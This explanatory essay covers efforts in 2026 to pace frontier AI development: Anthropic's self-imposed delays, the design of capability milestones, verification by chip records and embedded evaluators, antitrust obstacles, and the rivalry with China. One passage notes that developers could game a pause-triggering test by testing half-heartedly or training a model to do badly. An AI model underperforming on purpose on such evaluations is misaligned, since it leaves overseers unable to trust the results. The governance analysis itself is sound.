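Anthropic announced its own measures along with Amodei's second essay. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security researchers can still use it. It postponed pretraining of its next model from November until at least January, a delay of six weeks or more, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better safeguards against misuse. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security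 work. Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay.

Six weeks is substantial when, as Amodei says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants the law to require. If a new model came every 120 days, the 14-day wait would keep each one out of capabilities research for only about 12 percent of that period. Amodei also described the measures as experiments, so Anthropic can end them if rivals do not follow.

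It is hard to tell how much these pauses have slowed AI progress. When OpenAI restricted its training in the summer, it moved the computing power to other work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI's perplexity figures show large gains between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and a further gain in an unreleased model. Mowshowitz takes them as evidence that progress is accelerating. Progress might have been faster without the pauses, but pauses of two weeks and six weeks are short compared with the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

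Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced its measures. One morning's trading is weak evidence that a company can announce a modest slowdown without investors punishing it.

### Who gains from a slowdown

Some critics think Amodei wants to slow a race that his own company is winning. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made this point in September, when Anthropic was overtaking OpenAI commercially and preparing to go public. If everyone slows down by the same amount, the leader stays in front. The same month, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had led people to accuse it of regulatory capture, meaning shaping the rules for its own benefit.

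Amodei's September essay gives the critics some support. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a good reason for a leading company to agree, but it is less attractive to a company that hopes to overtake the leader. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the firm that is slightly ahead waits for its rival to catch up.

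In November Amodei replied that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also argued that a leading company is better placed to push others towards safer practices, but conceded that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company and sometimes does not, and that it could set a good example from second place.

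The details of the plan are a better defence than Anthropic's record. The plan's 14-day wait applies only to a model that advances the frontier, so it delays the leader and lets followers close the gap. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days could do the same on a larger scale if it exempted followers that were only catching up. Altman's support is also hard for the critics to explain, because by Karpf's account OpenAI was the company falling behind.

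Karpf's other objection was about enforcement. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. The November plan largely meets this objection by letting the government block training. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed the rules. Senate Democrats are preparing AI legislation for the Congress that meets in January, according to Parekh, but any bill would still need Trump's signature.

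## Can an agreed milestone slow frontier AI developers?

By December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted limits on how fast AI advances, but they had not agreed on one. A negotiated milestone could slow the companies down only if four things are true:

1. Developers race partly because they expect a large reward for being first.
2. They can agree on a milestone.
3. Others can check whether a company has reached it.
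4. Reaching it would reduce the pressure to race.

Each of these is open to a serious objection. Competition law and the rivalry with China could also block an agreement that would otherwise work.

### The reward for being first

The rewards look enormous. Karpf notes that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to go public. Governments are more interested in power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a belief that the first country to build AGI could dominate the world, and quotes Donald Trump's version of it, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

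The objection is that AI has no finish line where anyone collects such a prize. Companies earn revenue continuously and keep overtaking each other. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March 2026 that the country had at least five frontier labs and that every week one overtook another on some benchmark. A lead that lasts only a few weeks may not be worth taking risks for.

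But a lead can be valuable even if nobody ever wins outright. In Gan's model, a lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the commercial prize, instead of 33 percent. A three-month lead raises its chance to only 39 percent. Those figures depend on an assumption about how much speed matters, but a gain of six percentage points is worth a lot when the prize is so large. Some people also expect a lead to become permanent once AI can rapidly improve itself, though Rendall and colleagues note that others think espionage would soon erase it. Racing pressure depends on what the companies expect, even if those expectations are wrong, as when structural biologists raced to avoid a penalty that they greatly overestimated.

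The objection does rule out simply copying the genome truce. Collins and Venter could share the credit on one day because the public was about to decide who had won. An AI company's customers can switch to a better model at any time, so a joint announcement would not settle who gets their money. An agreement would have to reduce what a lead is worth over several years, or limit what a company can do with its lead.

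### Choosing a milestone

Unlike planes or missiles, AI is hard to count, and Rendall and colleagues describe existing assessments of its capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. Companies also withhold their newest models for a while, and any fixed test soon becomes too easy. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles about every four months. At that rate, models would reach a milestone within a year if it were set at tasks eight times as long as today's, and the companies could easily spend that year negotiating it.

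Companies can also game a test. They want high scores on benchmarks they use for advertising and may train their models on similar problems, but they would want a low score if the same benchmark triggered a pause. They could test a model half-heartedly or train it to do badly. Someone else would therefore have to run the test.

These are good reasons not to base an agreement on a definition of AGI, but a milestone can be much narrower. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A worrying result on any of the four could serve as the milestone. So could an action that a company can hardly take without knowing it, such as using a new model to help build the next one.

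Someone needs to replace tests that stop being useful. The unions of chemists and physicists updated their criteria for new elements before anyone had made the next ones, and a standing panel could do the same for AI. But the unions waited more than 25 years to revise their criteria, while an AI panel might have to revise its tests within a few months.

### Checking what a company has done

Outside evaluators can test a model for dangerous abilities, but only if the company hands it over. A company that wanted to hide its progress could give them an older model.

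Training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips, so records of what those chips were doing could reveal a training run that a company had not declared. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could then check the snapshots against the developer's account of the run. He also wanted governments to track the chips themselves, so that nobody could train in secret on an unregistered stockpile.

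Such records are less useful for enforcing a cap on capabilities research. Gan points out that a company uses the same chips to serve customers, make its models more capable and study their safety. Inspectors could see how busy the chips were but not which of these purposes they were being used for.

Embedded evaluators could find out by asking the people doing the work. Amodei regards such evaluators as the key to verifying any promise about pace, and wants them to examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. The White House accord also calls for its six signatories (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) to use an independent outside auditor. Both arrangements are voluntary.

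The audits may satisfy a company's board without reassuring its rivals. Gan notes that the accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing breaks down if a firm learns too late that its rival has been cheating. An evaluator could publish a statement saying only whether a company had kept to the agreed limit, which would reveal little about its technology. Anthropic's conditions for a pause are stricter. Felstead quotes the company as wanting several leading labs "in multiple countries" to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. Evaluators in California could not meet those conditions on their own.

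### Would the pressure fall?

A named goal can attract effort, as the Moon landing did. The race may also start again afterwards. The human genome rivals were competing over the mouse genome within months of their truce.

The effect of a milestone depends largely on what happens to the company that reaches it first. Whoever reached Kennedy's target could expect prestige. If crossing a threshold brings only a compulsory wait, companies should put much less effort into reaching it, though they would have a reason to hide that they had crossed it. A race that restarts after the wait is also less of a problem, because the wait is meant to give safety research time to catch up. A new threshold would have to be ready by then.

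The main designs leave companies with different reasons to hurry:

| What happens at the milestone | Example | Remaining reason to hurry | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals share the credit or the gains | The genome truce | The winner's larger share | Making the winner pay |
| Everyone waits | Coordinated pausing, proposed in 2023 | Being ahead when the wait begins | Getting everyone to stop |
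| Each company must show that its model is safe | The FDA's vaccine rules | Producing the evidence first | Knowing what evidence is enough |

AI companies would have to share money as well as credit. The windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would commit the winner to giving away some of its profits. OpenAI tried something similar in 2019, when it capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its non-profit. It gave up the caps in October 2025, before it had made a profit, which shows that a company can remove a limit it set for itself when it needs investors.

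The effect of giving away part of the prize also depends on who receives it. In the earlier example, cutting corners raised a team's chance of winning a 100-unit prize by 10 percentage points and cost it 5 units. If the winner gives 40 units to charity, the difference between winning and losing is 60 units, so cutting corners gains an expected 6 units and is still worthwhile. If the winner gives the 40 units to its rival, the difference is only 20 units and the expected gain is 2, which is less than the cost. Paying the loser is therefore much more effective, but it is also the version most likely to break competition law.

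In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. According to Felstead, this was because the labs weren't confident that the others would follow.

Later that year Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more detailed scheme called coordinated pausing. Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. The developers investigate the danger and resume work when the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The letter had asked for an immediate pause of at least six months, whereas under this scheme a pause begins and ends according to test results. The scheme was still a proposal when Felstead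 analysed it in June 2026.

A pause for every company can preserve the leader's advantage. Suppose one company is two months ahead when it reaches the threshold, and all of them then stop for three months. The leader is still two months ahead when they start again, so each company has a reason to hurry before the pause. If only the leader has to stop, its rival catches up after two months, and the leader gains nothing from being first. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days could work either way.

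**Requiring safety evidence.** The vaccine makers promised in 2020 not to apply for approval without evidence from a large trial, and the FDA could reject an application that lacked it. AI companies under such a rule may still race to produce the evidence, but they would at least do more safety research. Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models in June 2026, and Amodei's capability thresholds from November follow the same principle.

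The FDA knew what evidence to ask for because researchers could count how many people fell ill in each half of a trial. No comparable trial exists to test whether people will keep control of an AI system, so regulators could set a standard so low that it is a formality or so high that it amounts to a ban. This design still looks like the best of the three because it does not rely on a winner's generosity or require every company to stop at once, but it needs a regulator able to refuse approval.

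### What competition law allows

A pacing agreement is meant to make rivals compete less hard on speed, but competition law exists largely to stop companies from weakening the competition between them. Collaboration can be suspect because it reduces companies' economic incentive to compete, according to Lawfare.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds automatically, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. A pause is, on its face, an agreement not to develop and release products.

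Felstead argues that the risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.
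- If they sign a formal agreement to pause together, a court might condemn it automatically.

The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

A safety motive may not protect companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, price competition would lead to dangerous work. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, because the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who have no dealings with the companies. But a company could spend years in court before the question was settled, and would owe triple damages if it lost.

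A lawsuit has already accused four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported the claim on 21 September, nine days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. By then, the companies had publicly supported pacing but had not announced a shared limit.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust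 Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), who are critics of big technology companies, call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Congress has considered something narrower. Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a limited antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). In November, antitrust experts were still debating whether there should be an exemption. Almost none of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wanted Congress to write one. Most thought existing law could cope, preferably with guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition.

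The agencies used to offer more reassurance. Their guidelines from 2000 included a safe harbour, meaning conditions under which they would not normally challenge a collaboration. The Biden administration withdrew the guidelines, which ITIF criticises in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into what should replace them. ICLE, a research centre, wants to restore the general safe harbour for companies with a combined market share of up to 20 percent, or 25 percent for joint research. That would hardly help the leading AI developers, whose combined share is surely larger. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for a safe harbour specifically for work on AI safety and cybersecurity, which would be more useful.

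Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Just Security warns that getting one often takes months. But according to ProMarket, the department issued several quickly during the pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to work together on protective equipment. A letter makes later enforcement much less likely but does not rule it out. Miller argues in *4 Paths to AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

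European law poses a similar problem. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. An AI pause would differ from that case because it would hold back a technology that may cause harm rather than one that reduces it. Article 101 also exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. AI companies would have to show that an agreement to slow down met all of those conditions.

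The cleanest solution is a law requiring every company to stop at the same threshold because, as Felstead points out, obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Congress may be more receptive from January, when Parekh expects Democrats to take control of both houses.

### The problem of China

A law that binds only American companies would leave Chinese developers free to catch up. Amodei said in an interview with ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. If the two countries were level, the United States would have to worry both that China's AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate, and he saw no good options in that case.

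Amodei wants to protect the lead with export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. He prefers staying ahead by holding a rival back to doing so by going faster, because it leaves time for safety. Anthropic also argues that democracies rather than authoritarian governments should decide how the most capable AI develops. Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, has opposed Amodei on China all year, according to Parekh.

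The American lead may be too small for this plan. *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported in July that Moonshot was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Six months of caution would use up a quarter of a two-year lead but all of a six-month one. Slowing the American companies might also slow the Chinese ones, to the extent that they learn from American models, but probably by less.

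Export controls also make cooperation harder, since the United States would be asking China to trust an agreement while trying to keep China behind. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and fear that American talk of a race could provoke one. Chinese companies are ambitious, however. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as the company's goal, though DeepSeek was also among 17 Chinese companies that signed safety commitments in December 2024. Like the White House accord, those commitments did not limit how fast companies could develop AI.

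Official talks have made modest progress. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help the two governments understand an accident, but neither could use it to check whether the other had stopped a training run.

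Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might apply to China and the United States as well as to two firms. If so, the two countries could hold back without trusting each other, provided that each feared a disaster enough and could quickly see if the other sped up. The second condition is harder to meet, because neither country is likely to welcome the other's inspectors into its data centres. Until they can verify each other's pace, an agreement among American developers could probably delay them only as long as the lead over China allows.

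### What rivals could safely share

The genome laboratories reduced the value of secrecy by publishing their data every day. In Gan's model, AI labs that published their capability findings daily would slow to the pace of a common rule. But a human DNA sequence is harmless to almost everyone who downloads it, whereas a method for building more capable AI could help a careless developer. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, is riskier still, because anyone with enough computing power can then run the model and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

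Sharing only safety results avoids most of that danger, but it would not ease the competition, because each company would still gain as much from being ahead. In Gan's model, sharing that made every lab's safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs did not speed up. But the labs would feel safer and raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent. If safety research became twice as productive, they would race as fast as the model permits, and the chance would still fall to 44 percent. Sharing safety results is therefore well worth doing, but it is no substitute for a limit on speed.

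Just Security cites the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as an existing example of limited collaboration. Amodei argues that published safety methods also spread through competition, because job candidates favour companies with responsible practices and rivals then copy those practices. Lawfare notes that giving competitors access to unreleased models or confidential safety research would be legally less certain. The SNP Consortium eased its antitrust problem by giving its map to everyone. AI companies could likewise publish a better way of monitoring their models, but not a technique for getting past the safeguards.
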